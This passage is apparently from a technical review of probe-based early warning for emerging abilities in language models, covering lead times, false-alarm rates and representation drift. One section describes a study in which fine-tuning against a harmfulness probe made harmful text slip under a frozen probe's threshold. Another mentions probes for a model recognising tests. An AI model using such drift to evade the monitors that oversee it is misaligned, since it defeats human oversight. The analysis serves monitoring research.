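A constant forecast is also a strong baseline for the 30 small models. A developer who had seen those runs could predict, without monitoring anything, that copying would emerge between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor narrows that 1,750-step window to 300 steps.

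### Intervals and coverage

Howe obtained the 300-step interval by split conformal prediction. Howe added 975 steps to each alarm time to predict the event time, measured the prediction errors on 15 calibration runs, and chose an interval wide enough to cover the event in 90% of new runs. With so few calibration runs, the standard small-sample correction uses the largest of the 15 errors as the margin on each side of the prediction. The resulting forecast places the event 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm.

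Coverage is the share of runs in which the event falls inside the forecast interval. If new runs resemble the calibration runs, the largest-error rule gives an average coverage of at least 15/16, or about 94%. The interval covered all 15 held-out runs. Howe then tested the rule, without changing it, once on each of two new settings. The interval covered 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the data, and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

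The fixed interval works only if emergence takes about as long as before. Halving the learning rate multiplied the gap between alarm and event by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. With the halved learning rate, a gap of 975 steps becomes about 2,200, which is far outside the interval.

Howe therefore switched to a ratio. Across 80 runs, the alarm came 74% to 90% of the way to the event, with a median of 84%. The new rule places the event at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. In a final test at another learning rate, the event fell within that range in all five runs.

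This success is modest because the new interval is much wider. After an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480. That is 1,375 steps, almost as wide as the 1,750-step window that required no monitoring. The ratio is more useful after a change of recipe, when the dates from earlier runs no longer apply. In the five test runs, the events came at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, so a narrower interval may be possible, but it would need testing on new runs.

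### Blocked runs and the trap language

The 30 models all learned to copy, so they can't be used to test for false alarms. Howe trained 15 more that could not learn to copy, and the alarm did not go off for any of them. Ten were trained on the same artificial language without any repetition, so copying was no help. The other five had only one layer, and the induction head has to be in a later layer than the first.

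The precursor score never exceeded 0.061 in the ten runs without repetition, although Howe had expected the previous-token head to form there too. In this language, the next token depends only on the current one, so looking further back is useless unless the text repeats. Because the precursor was useless in these runs, they were a weak test of the alarm.

As a harder test, Howe designed a "trap" language in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one. This makes the previous-token head useful even to a model that never learns to copy. The precursor raised a false alarm in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

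A linear probe could fail in the same way whenever the information it reads is useful for something else. Suppose a developer uses a probe for the sum of two digits to warn of multi-digit addition. The probe's accuracy could rise because the model is learning single-digit sums, even if the model never learns to carry.

Howe fixed this with a combined rule that requires both the precursor and a small improvement in copying at the same evaluation. The copying signal isn't reliable alone either, since it went off too early in two of ten trap-language runs that later learned to copy. The combined rule raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs that learned to copy, its alarms came in the same order as the events, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

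The combined rule is a clear improvement, but its second half already measures behaviour, so the rule can't warn a developer before the model shows the first trace of the ability. The blocked runs are also a fairly easy test of that half, because a model that can't learn to copy is unlikely to show even a small improvement. A harder test would use models whose copying starts to improve and then stalls below 2 nats.

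### How much zero false alarms can show

Across all its language experiments, Howe's paper reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs for correctly combined signals. If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 33 runs, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 8.7%. Only the ten trap-language runs test the combined rule where the precursor alone would trigger an alarm, and for those the bound is 26%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require 299 blocked runs without a false alarm.

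Howe's work is an unreviewed, single-author preprint. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository before running the tests, which is weaker than registering them with an outside body. The paper reports many failed predictions, including several that count against its own methods, which makes the successes more credible. But the tests covered only small models and one ability whose precursor researchers already understood. For most abilities that would worry a developer, nobody knows of a precursor to monitor.

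### Watching many abilities at once

A false-alarm rate that looks low in one experiment can be a serious problem for a developer who monitors many abilities, most of which won't emerge in a given run. If a share π of the monitored abilities will emerge, the alarm catches a share *c* of those, and it goes off for a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alarms that are correct is

π*c* / (π*c* + (1 − π)*f*)

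Suppose the developer monitors 100 abilities, of which five will emerge during the run, and the alarms catch 90% of those. On average, 4.5 alarms are correct. The number of false ones depends on *f*:

| False-alarm rate per ability, over the whole run | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 83% |
| 5% | 4.75 | 49% |
| 8.7% (upper bound from 33 runs) | 8.3 | 35% |
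| 26% (upper bound from 10 runs) | 24.6 | 15% |

At the 5% cap, about half of the alarms are false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts more behavioural tests, but it would be very expensive if every alarm stopped the run.

These rates apply to the whole run, and each checkpoint is another chance for a false alarm. With 200 checkpoints and a 1% chance of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%, if the checkpoints are independent. To keep the rate for the whole run at 5%, the rate at each checkpoint must be about 0.026%.

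For a linear probe on a balanced two-valued label with 40 test items, this means setting the alarm at 32 correct answers, or 80%. A probe performing at chance gets at least 31 right 0.034% of the time, which is slightly too often. Errors at successive checkpoints are correlated, so this calculation is probably too strict. A developer can avoid the independence assumption by counting false alarms over complete blocked runs, as Howe does. A threshold of 80% is well above chance, so an alarm based on only 40 test items may go off too late to be useful. More test items would allow a lower threshold.

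### Forecasts from fine-tuning, weight norms and losses

An older approach forecasts an ability from the model's behaviour after fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, which means earlier in their development. The more examples they used, the earlier this happened. They modelled the loss at which performance takes off as

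*E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)^α + *C*

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and the other constants come from fitting the formula to the results. They then extrapolated *D* down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict when the model would manage without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true loss. On the MMLU exam, emergence required 4.3 times as much compute as the model had received at the earliest successful forecast. The factor was 3.9 on school mathematics problems, but only 1.9 on a common-sense test and 2.3 on a grammar test.

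A factor of 4.3 means that the forecast was possible with 23% of the necessary compute, whereas Howe's alarm typically comes 84% of the way to the event. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the fine-tuning forecasts apply across model sizes. Fine-tuning also has the advantage of needing no known precursor. However, the larger models do learn all four tasks, so the experiment can't measure false alarms. To use the method for a dangerous ability, a developer would also have to train the model to do the dangerous task.

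Chance may limit forecasts across model sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* argues that sudden jumps can occur when some random seeds produce a model that has the ability and others don't, even though the odds of getting one that does change gradually with scale. If so, it would be better to forecast a probability than a single point of emergence.

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a formula that predicts the grokking delay with an average error of 17.7% on 26 held-out runs. The longest delay tested was 41 times the shortest, so this is good accuracy over a wide range. But the error in the delay is undefined for a run that never groks, so the average error can't replace a false-alarm rate.

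In 2026, Hennick and Corlouer proposed a warning signal that needs no labels for the ability. They track the losses on a fixed set of examples over a sliding window of training steps and compute the covariance between examples. If many losses start to move together, one eigenvalue of the covariance matrix grows much larger than the rest, which may mean that the network is learning something the examples share. They use the variance of the eigenvalues as the signal. Howe objects that the work reports no lead time, calibration or false-alarm rate.

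Howe's own experience supports the objection. A different label-free spectral signal gave a 34,200-step lead in an initial validation on the grokking runs. In a follow-up test, it raised false alarms on new negative runs and turned out to detect mostly the altered training recipe rather than the approach of grokking. A signal without labels could in principle warn of abilities nobody thought to probe for, but it gives the developer less help in finding what caused the alarm.

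### What AI developers report

No AI developer's system card or safety framework seems to report a lead time or false-alarm rate for linear probes followed across training checkpoints. The closest example is Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, as described in *White-Box Interpretability*, a third party's online summary. According to the summary, Anthropic used contrastive probes to measure whether the model recognised tests, and analysed individual features in several early versions of the model. The summary describes no rule for raising an alarm during training. It also notes that a feature's effects can change during post-training, so a threshold set on an early version may not suit a later one.

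A developer may use such probes internally without publishing the results. But scoring them would be difficult even with full access, because a laboratory usually trains its largest model only once and has no blocked copy to compare it with. Howe suggests building a library of blocked runs by removing the training signal that an ability needs. This is currently affordable only for much smaller models, so the developer would also have to show that the false-alarm rate holds for the largest model.

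## How representation drift can imitate or hide a real change

Using a probe as an alarm means assuming that its score moves because the network has learned or lost something. Drift can move the score by itself, or cancel a movement that learning would have caused. The term "drift" comes from neuroscience, where it describes neural activity that keeps changing while behaviour stays stable. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) points out that rotating a layer's code can completely reorganise what single neurons do without affecting behaviour.

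For checkpoints, drift is defined by where and how activations encode a label. The definition can't require stable behaviour, because the network's behaviour is supposed to improve during training.

### Forms of drift

Drift can take several forms, often at the same time:

- Rotation: the direction that separates the classes turns, while distances between activations stay the same.
- Translation: every activation shifts by the same vector.
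- Rescaling: activations grow or shrink, either uniformly or by a different factor in each coordinate.
- Change of effective dimension: the activations spread over more or fewer directions.
- Movement: the information becomes easiest to read at a different layer or token position.

Rotation, translation and rescaling all have the form *h*′ = *Ah* + *t*, where *A* is an invertible matrix and *t* a fixed vector. A new probe can undo the change exactly, as it can with an invertible random layer. Its weights *w*′ = *A*^(−T)*w* and constant *b*′ = *b* − *w*′ · *t* give every example the same score as before, so the label is just as decodable.

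Rotation is the easiest form of drift to analyse, but drift in practice involves more than rotation. In Dingeto's experiments, undoing the rotation alone recovered about half of what the frozen probes had lost. The late changes that Sharon and Dar observed can't be pure rotation either, because they showed up in linear CKA, which ignores rotation and uniform rescaling.

### Why training permits drift

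Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse the simplest case, a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps. It computes *W*₂*W*₁*x*, and its hidden activations are *h* = *W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ gives

(*W*₂*Q*⁻¹)(*QW*₁)*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

The output is the same for every input because the second layer compensates for *Q*, but the hidden activations are now *Qh*, and a frozen probe was fitted to *h*. Braun and colleagues randomly moved a network's weights among such equivalent settings. The error of a linear decoder fitted at the start rose rapidly, although the network's output never changed.

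The loss is the same for every *Q*, so its gradient doesn't hold the activations in place, and noise in training can shift them. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) reports this drift in a two-layer network trained on linear regression, where the hidden representation gradually rotated at random.

Some pressures narrow the choice of *Q*. For example, if random noise disturbs the weights, networks with small activations and small output weights have the lowest expected loss. This limits how much *Q* can stretch the representation, but Braun and colleagues show that even these networks are unique only up to a rotation or reflection.

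Nonlinear steps rule out an arbitrary *Q*, but some changes still leave the network's output the same. In a ReLU network, where neurons output zero for any negative input, swapping two neurons has no effect on the output. Neither does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, or adding neurons that no later layer uses.

Representations can change much more freely if only the predicted labels have to stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted label of every training image stayed the same. They deliberately optimised for this, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a change. A transformer is probably more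 constrained, because each layer adds to a running total that all later layers read, and those layers would have to adjust together.

The network's output can also change while the probed layer stays the same, if all the learning takes place in later layers. No probe on that layer, frozen or refitted, would detect the change.

### The accuracy of a frozen probe

A two-class model shows how far drift can distort a frozen probe's score. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the activation be

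*h* = *y*μ*u* + σ*ε*

Here *u* is a direction of length one and *ε* is standard normal noise, independent in each coordinate. The class means lie at ±μ along *u*, and σ is the noise around them. Now take a probe with no constant term, whose weight vector *w* has length one and makes an angle θ with *u*. Its score is

*w* · *h* = *y*μ cos θ + σ*z*

where *z* is a standard normal number, because projecting *ε* onto any direction of length one gives standard normal noise. The probe is right when the score has the same sign as *y*, so

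accuracy = Φ(μ cos θ / σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. For AUROC, the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one has mean 2μ cos θ and standard deviation √2 σ, which gives Φ(√2 μ cos θ / σ). A refitted probe with unlimited training data has θ = 0 and an accuracy of Φ(μ/σ).

The table shows four ways in which a frozen probe can mislead. The ratio μ/σ is 2 except where stated.

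| | What changes | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False loss | θ goes from 0° to 90° | 97.7% to 50% | 97.7% throughout |
| False emergence | θ goes from 90° to 0° | 50% to 97.7% | 97.7% throughout |
| Hidden gain | μ/σ goes from 1 to 2, θ from 0° to 60° | 84.1% throughout | 84.1% to 97.7% |
| Translation | Both classes shift by 2σ along *w* | 97.7% to 75% | 97.7% throughout |

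In a false loss, the frozen probe's accuracy falls to chance even though the classes are as far apart as before. Accuracy is still 92.1% after 45° of rotation, then drops 42 points to chance over the next 45°. A steady rotation therefore looks like a plateau followed by a collapse, which a developer could easily mistake for sudden forgetting.

An angle near 90° is a reasonable assumption because, in a space of 1,024 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.03. If the class direction drifts until it is unrelated to the old one, the probe's accuracy will usually be within three points of chance. Duan's results after fine-tuning fit a milder form of this pattern, since retrained probes recovered most of what frozen probes had lost.

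A researcher studying a finished run risks finding false emergence if they fit the probe at the last checkpoint, where the ability is clearest, and apply it to all the earlier ones. Suppose the information is present from the start, but the class direction turns steadily by 90° over 10,000 steps. The probe's accuracy starts at 50%, passes 70% at about step 1,700 and 90% at about step 4,400, then levels off, just like a learning curve. The curve shows only when the direction settled, so a lead time calculated from it would be meaningless.

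A hidden gain is probably the worst case for early warning, because the representation improves and the probe gives no sign of it. If the separation between the classes doubles while its direction rotates 60° away from the probe, the separation along the probe doesn't change, because cos 60° is one half. AUROC is also unchanged, at 92.1% for both checkpoints. With a slightly larger rotation, the score would fall even though the representation had improved.

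Translation can lower a probe's accuracy without changing its AUROC. If every score falls by 2σ, the positive class is centred on the probe's boundary and the negative class is 4σ below it. The probe then gets half of the positives and almost all of the negatives right, for an average of 75%. AUROC stays at 99.8%, and lowering the threshold by 2σ restores the old accuracy. Until then, nearly all the errors are missed positives. A shift in the other direction would produce false alarms instead.

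Rescaling can have a similar effect when the boundary doesn't pass through the origin. Suppose the two classes have average projections of 3σ and 7σ along *w*, with the boundary at 5σ. If all activations double, the averages move to 6σ and 14σ and the noise doubles, but the boundary stays at 5σ. Most of the negative class is now on the wrong side, and accuracy falls from 97.7% to 65%.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides a real example of translation. The paper fine-tuned language models that comply with harmful requests, using a harmfulness probe's score as the training signal. With a frozen linear probe, the scores for harmful and benign text fell together until the harmful text crossed the boundary and the probe stopped flagging it. However, the models' average harmfulness, as rated by an automated judge, stayed above 0.40.

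New linear probes could still separate the two kinds of text. At the best layer, their AUROC was 0.88 for one model, the same as before fine-tuning, and 0.90 for the other, up from 0.89. When the probe was instead updated throughout fine-tuning, its weight vector turned by up to about 90°. These changes are larger than we should expect from ordinary training, because this training rewarded the models for crossing the probe's boundary.

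### How refitted probes can mislead

Refitting the probe at every checkpoint solves all four problems in the table, at least when there is plenty of training data. But the resulting curve can stay flat while the network reorganises, or rise because the same information has become easier to fit.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* gives an example of a reorganisation that probe accuracy can't show. The paper compared untrained, partly trained and fully trained versions of OLMo-3 7B, a 32-layer language model. By the middle of training, probes for moral content scored close to 100% at many layers. Between then and the end of training, the layer with the most influence on the model's morally relevant output moved from layer 5 to layer 0. Average influence per layer also grew, from 0.01 in the untrained model to 7.95 in the fully trained one, although some of that growth may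 have come before the probes saturated.

*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar finding in BERT models. The directions used by refitted probes kept rotating late in training, even on tasks where the probes' scores had levelled off.

Comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one doesn't fully separate drift from learning either. In the two-class model, a 60° rotation lowers the frozen probe's accuracy by 13.6 points when μ/σ is 2, but by only 2.3 points when μ/σ is 4. The gap between the probes therefore depends on both how far the direction has turned and how well separated the classes are. Ravulapalli and Chadha make the same reservation about their own frozen and refitted curves. They conclude that the frozen probe had become less compatible with the model, but don't claim to have measured how much of the loss was due to rotation.

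A refitted score can also rise simply because the activations have grown. Researchers often fit probes with a penalty λ‖*w*‖², which discourages large weights. If training multiplies every activation by *c*, the weights *w*/*c* give the same scores as before, and their penalty is

λ‖*w*/*c*‖² = (λ/*c*²)‖*w*‖²

The probe therefore behaves as if the activations had stayed the same and the penalty had shrunk to λ/*c*². Suppose the first coordinate has class means at ±1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, while the second has means at ±0.1 and noise of 0.05. The second coordinate is more reliable, but the probe needs a large weight to use it. With λ = 1, a least-squares probe trained on unlimited data makes little use of it and is 84.6% accurate. If all activations grow tenfold, the same λ acts like 0.01, and accuracy rises to 95.3% even though only the scale of the activations has changed.

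*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) avoids this by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting. The paper on training against probes calculated a scaling factor only once, before fine-tuning, so changes in scale could still affect its later probes, though their penalty was small.

A fall in effective dimension also makes a probe easier to fit, because the probe then needs fewer examples. The simplest probe for the two-class model uses the average of *yh* over *n* training examples as its weight vector. This average is μ*u* plus noise of length about σ√(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of dimensions, and nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to *u*. Even a freshly fitted probe therefore makes an angle with the true direction, given by

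cos θ ≈ 1 / √(1 + *d*σ²/(*n*μ²))

With 160 examples and μ/σ = 2, a probe on 1,024 dimensions is about 52° from the best direction and scores 89% on new examples. If the activations shrink to only 64 dimensions, the angle falls to about 18° and accuracy rises to 97%, though the classes are no further apart. Billa found that the spread of the activations fell sharply in the first 1,000 steps on every task, so easier fitting may account for part of any early rise in those probes' scores.

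The same calculation shows why the angle between two refitted probes can be a poor measure of rotation. Two 1,024-dimensional probes, each fitted to a separate sample of 160 examples from the same checkpoint, would be about 67° apart even without drift.

Ravulapalli and Chadha report a case in which the input that was easier to fit didn't contain more information. They trained one decoder to identify the right answer from Pythia-1.4B's final activation, and another to identify it from the scores that the model computes from that activation for 25 possible answers. The scores can't contain more information than the activation, but at step 1,000, on questions the model got wrong, the decoder that used the scores had a log loss 1.81 lower than the one that used the activation.

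Neither decoder was clearly better than chance (4%). The decoder trained on the activation got 4.7% right, and the one trained on the scores got 2.6%. The difference in loss is therefore probably due to overconfidence in the activation decoder, which had to fit 2,048 numbers per example with only 20 training examples for each answer. At the end of training, the two losses were nearly the same on the model's errors.

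A refitted probe can also miss information that has moved to another layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) fitted probes to a vision model before and after fine-tuning. When the new images differed substantially from those used in pretraining, the middle layers gave the best accuracy before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers. Probing only the final layer would therefore exaggerate what the model had learned, because the middle layers already held some of the information needed for the task.

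The bias can also go the other way. In Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the gap between the best layer and the final layer widened throughout pretraining, so a final-layer probe would have increasingly understated the decodable information.

The choice of token position raises the same problem. In four of the six model families in *Represented but misread*, even refitted probes for authorship became less accurate at the final position after post-training, on at least one collection of texts. Someone who probed only that position might conclude that the models had lost information that was still readable earlier in the prompt.

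*Two Timescales of Forgetting* fits a probe to the activations after every layer, at the first token where the information could be complete, and reports the highest test accuracy. This finds the information even if it has moved to a different layer, but picking the best layer biases the reported accuracy upward.

### Whether easier reading counts as a real change

Suppose a label becomes easier to fit while the amount of information about it stays the same. Whether this counts as a real change in the network depends on what one expects a representation to do.

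Müller-Eberstein and colleagues argue that how easily a probe can be fitted should count when judging what a network encodes. Like Voita and Titov, they take a short description length as a sign that the network encodes a label consistently, and their version includes the bits needed to transmit the probe itself. By this measure, BERT's encoding of parts of speech kept improving after 10,000 steps, by which point the probe's score had levelled off.

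A strict information standard would also exclude most of what networks learn. The prompt "17 + 25 =" determines the answer, so an ideal decoder could recover 42 from the input before training begins. The network's layers can't add to that information. They can only rearrange it into a form that limited decoders, including the network's own later layers, can use.

The counterargument is that a probe and the model's later layers have different limits. Ravulapalli and Chadha describe the probe as an external decoder, separate from the model's own readout. Many transformers normalise activations before each layer reads them, so a tenfold increase in activation scale may greatly help a penalised probe while barely helping the network. A fall in effective dimension also helps a probe trained on 160 examples, but the model's output head, trained on billions of tokens, is much less likely to be short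 of data.

The evidence doesn't settle the matter in general. During the first stage of OLMo-2-7B's post-training, the accuracy of Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe rose from 0.787 to 0.953, while the model's failures to recall the right answer fell from 194 to 58 out of 400. The underlying representation became easier to read as the model's behaviour improved, but the comparison can't show when that representation formed.

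Dingeto trained a model to move its activations towards a simplified reconstruction of themselves. This made some content unreadable even to new probes, but the model predicted text as well as before. Dingeto concludes that the information was gone, though the probe results show only that it was no longer linearly readable.

Whether a label becoming easier to fit should count as a real change probably depends on the cause. A rise in μ/σ should count, because it helps any linear readout. Growth in scale shouldn't count if the next layer normalises it away. A fall in effective dimension is a real change in the network's geometry but weak evidence of a coming ability, because it may only compensate for the probe having too few examples.

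## How far representations drift in trained models

Real models may drift much less than the worked examples, which assume large rotations and shifts. Most measurements of drift come from fine-tuning, but early warning mainly concerns pretraining, the much longer stage in which a language model learns from general text. Two studies come closer to pretraining. Dingeto tested linear probes on what were probably very small models, and the probes failed within 1,500 steps. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tested nonlinear probes on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the best probes lasted for more than a million steps.

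### Continued training of small models

The accuracy of Dingeto's frozen probes fell close to chance with all three random seeds. The paper doesn't name the model, but it was probably one of Dingeto's small transformers, which have eight layers and 256-dimensional activations. These transformers learn from scratch to predict short stories built from templates, with slots for details such as a name, a place and an object.

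The probes also failed on models trained from other seeds. Dingeto restored them with an affine alignment map (a matrix plus a fixed shift) fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations. But six of the nine restored cases appear to be pairs of models with different seeds, so only three would concern drift during training. The six cases with different seeds show that a map can work even between networks trained separately, so a working map is not evidence that two checkpoints are close.

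The finding that rotation explains about half of the drift has an even narrower basis. It comes from three pairs of models, and only one pair consists of a model and its own later checkpoint. Maps that changed activations along only one or four directions recovered almost nothing. Nearly full recovery required both rotating and stretching the activations along 16 to 64 directions.

It is hard to judge how much training 1,500 steps represents. Dingeto's main experiments on these small models ran for 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the drift test used similar settings, 1,500 steps is half of one of those runs. It is only about 1% of Pythia's 143,000 steps.

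Dingeto also continued training Pythia-160M for 2,000 steps on web text and trained new probes at each saved checkpoint to detect whether particular words had occurred in the preceding text. The probes' AUROC went from 0.768 to 0.770 for one group of words and from 0.796 to 0.793 for another. The information stayed about equally decodable, but because no probe was kept frozen across checkpoints, these results don't show how far its coordinates moved.

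A second copy of Pythia lost decodable information much faster. Dingeto had trained this copy with extra linear outputs to keep the words decodable, which raised the AUROC for the first group to 0.983. After Dingeto removed those outputs, the AUROC fell to 0.827 within 250 steps and 0.789 within 2,000. The probe was refit at each checkpoint, so a stale probe did not cause the drop. Ordinary language-model training can evidently make information less decodable within a few hundred steps if only an extra objective was keeping it decodable.

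### Probes that predict benchmark success

Liu and colleagues (not the group that followed RoBERTa) wanted to predict a model's test results during pretraining without generating answers. Their main probe is a small transformer that receives activations from all 32 layers of OLMo3-7B and predicts the probability of a correct answer. They created the labels by sampling eight answers to each training question. The questions came from six benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming. AUROC here measures how well the predictions separate questions that the model gets right at least half the time from the rest.

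They also built a probe with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table compares probes fitted at step 200,000 with probes refitted at each checkpoint.

| AUROC at step | 200,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, frozen | 0.764 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 0.741 |
| Small transformer, refitted | 0.764 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.771 |
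| LoRA probe, frozen | 0.674 | 0.646 | 0.596 | 0.583 |
| LoRA probe, refitted | 0.674 | 0.710 | 0.643 | 0.674 |

At the last checkpoint, the frozen transformer probe still had an AUROC of 0.751, while the frozen LoRA probe had dropped to 0.568. Liu and colleagues suggest that the LoRA probe fails because its added weights work only with the model weights they were trained with, and pretraining keeps changing the model weights. Both probes were tested on the same checkpoints, so the transformer probe's stability doesn't show that the model's internals stayed the same.

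The transformer probe also kept most of its performance on a second model, Apertus-8B. A probe fitted at step 400,000 scored 0.781 at that step and 0.743 at step 2,627,000, where a new probe scored 0.786.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the relationship between activations and success is an invariant property of the architecture. This conclusion seems too strong, because questions that are hard for one checkpoint are often hard for the next. A probe that had only learned to recognise hard questions would transfer well however much the model changed. To rule this out, they would need a baseline that uses only the text of the question, but their two baselines use the model's loss and a linear probe.

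Their test on damaged models makes this explanation more plausible. They added random noise to the weights of the step-800,000 checkpoint, which cut its average success rate from 49.8% to 29.2%. The probe's average prediction fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%, less than a third of the true drop. Yet the AUROC of the probe fitted at that checkpoint fell only slightly, from 0.789 to 0.760. The probe could still rank the questions while missing most of the model's loss of ability. Early warning depends on detecting such changes in overall ability, so a stable AUROC on this task is weak evidence that a probe would be useful for early warning.

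The study also can't show whether linear probes trained at one pretraining checkpoint still work at later ones. Liu and colleagues report no transfer test for the linear baseline, which had an average AUROC of 0.581 at step 800,000 and was at or below chance on the two mathematics benchmarks. Their earliest OLMo checkpoint was at step 200,000, so the results don't cover earlier training, when representations probably change fastest.

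### Fine-tuning and quantisation

Duan tested frozen linear probes on updated versions of two finished chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The updates were LoRA fine-tuning and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. Duan counted each combination of model, probe target, update, layer and probe-training sample as one cell, for a total of 2,520 cells.

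| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The difference between fine-tuning and quantisation is large in both models. This makes sense because quantisation is designed to preserve what the network computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change it.

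The number of cells makes the percentages look more precise than they are. The merged adapters are the same LoRA weights stored differently, and they fail in almost exactly the same cells. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells therefore come from only eight separately trained updates, four for each model. Duan's 95% interval for LoRA, 39.8% to 47.0%, treats the cells as independent and is probably much too narrow. Still, a single odd training run is unlikely to explain the result. When Duan trained the safety adapter with three different seeds, the median changes differed by at most 0.024.

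New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cells Duan checked. Most of the loss therefore came from drift, and the information was still in the activations.

The loss also depended heavily on what the probe was looking for:

| Probe target | Median AUROC before update | Median change | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests a model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% |
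| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% |

These percentages include the quantisation cells, which make up a third of each row. Quantisation produced only 16 of the 768 large falls, so the rate for personal information under fine-tuning alone must be between 82% and 86%.

The most fragile probes were also the weakest to begin with, which explains part of the pattern. In the two-class model from the previous section, a 45° rotation lowers an AUROC of 0.848 by 0.082 but an AUROC of 0.993 by 0.035, so the same drift would count as a large fall for the personal-information probe but not for the refusal probe. However, the median changes in the table correspond to rotations of about 47° for the personal-information probe and 23° for the refusal probe, so the personal-information direction also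 seems to have moved further. Duan points out that some of the adapters were trained to remove personal information, which may have changed the features that the probe used.

### Released updates and frozen thresholds

Shire and Kim measured how badly a frozen threshold can perform while AUROC holds steady. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones, and kept the probes and thresholds fixed while they replaced the model with a later public version. They tested 16 updates and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons. The updates fell into two groups. Most in the first group turned a base model into an instruction-following one, while the second group consisted of new releases and successive post-training stages of instruction models.

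The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The worst case was the update from Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruction-following version, where the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
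|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning to preference training | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

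The ratios are averages over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, which is why the first is 17.4 and not 15. The prompt format also changed between OLMo's base model and its supervised fine-tuned version, so the change in weights may not explain the whole increase.

The updates changed both the average and the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim tried to reproduce each new false-positive rate by adjusting the old benign scores. Matching only the new average came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 73% of 63 cells, and also matching the standard deviation raised this to 90.5%. The method needs scores from after the update, so it can help explain the change but can't forecast it.

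A developer who uses a frozen probe as an alarm, with a threshold set for a chosen false alarm rate at one checkpoint, can't assume the same rate at the next, even if AUROC has barely moved. The direction of the error is also unpredictable. The Mistral update from base to instruct would have overwhelmed the developer with alarms, while the update from v0.1 to v0.2 of the instruct model would have halved the number of harmful prompts caught.

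### Repairing the probe or the threshold

The simplest repair is to keep the probe unchanged and reset its threshold. Shire and Kim ran stored benign prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the nine comparisons from the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate on other benign prompts to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The method requires no new labels because the developer already knows the stored prompts are benign.

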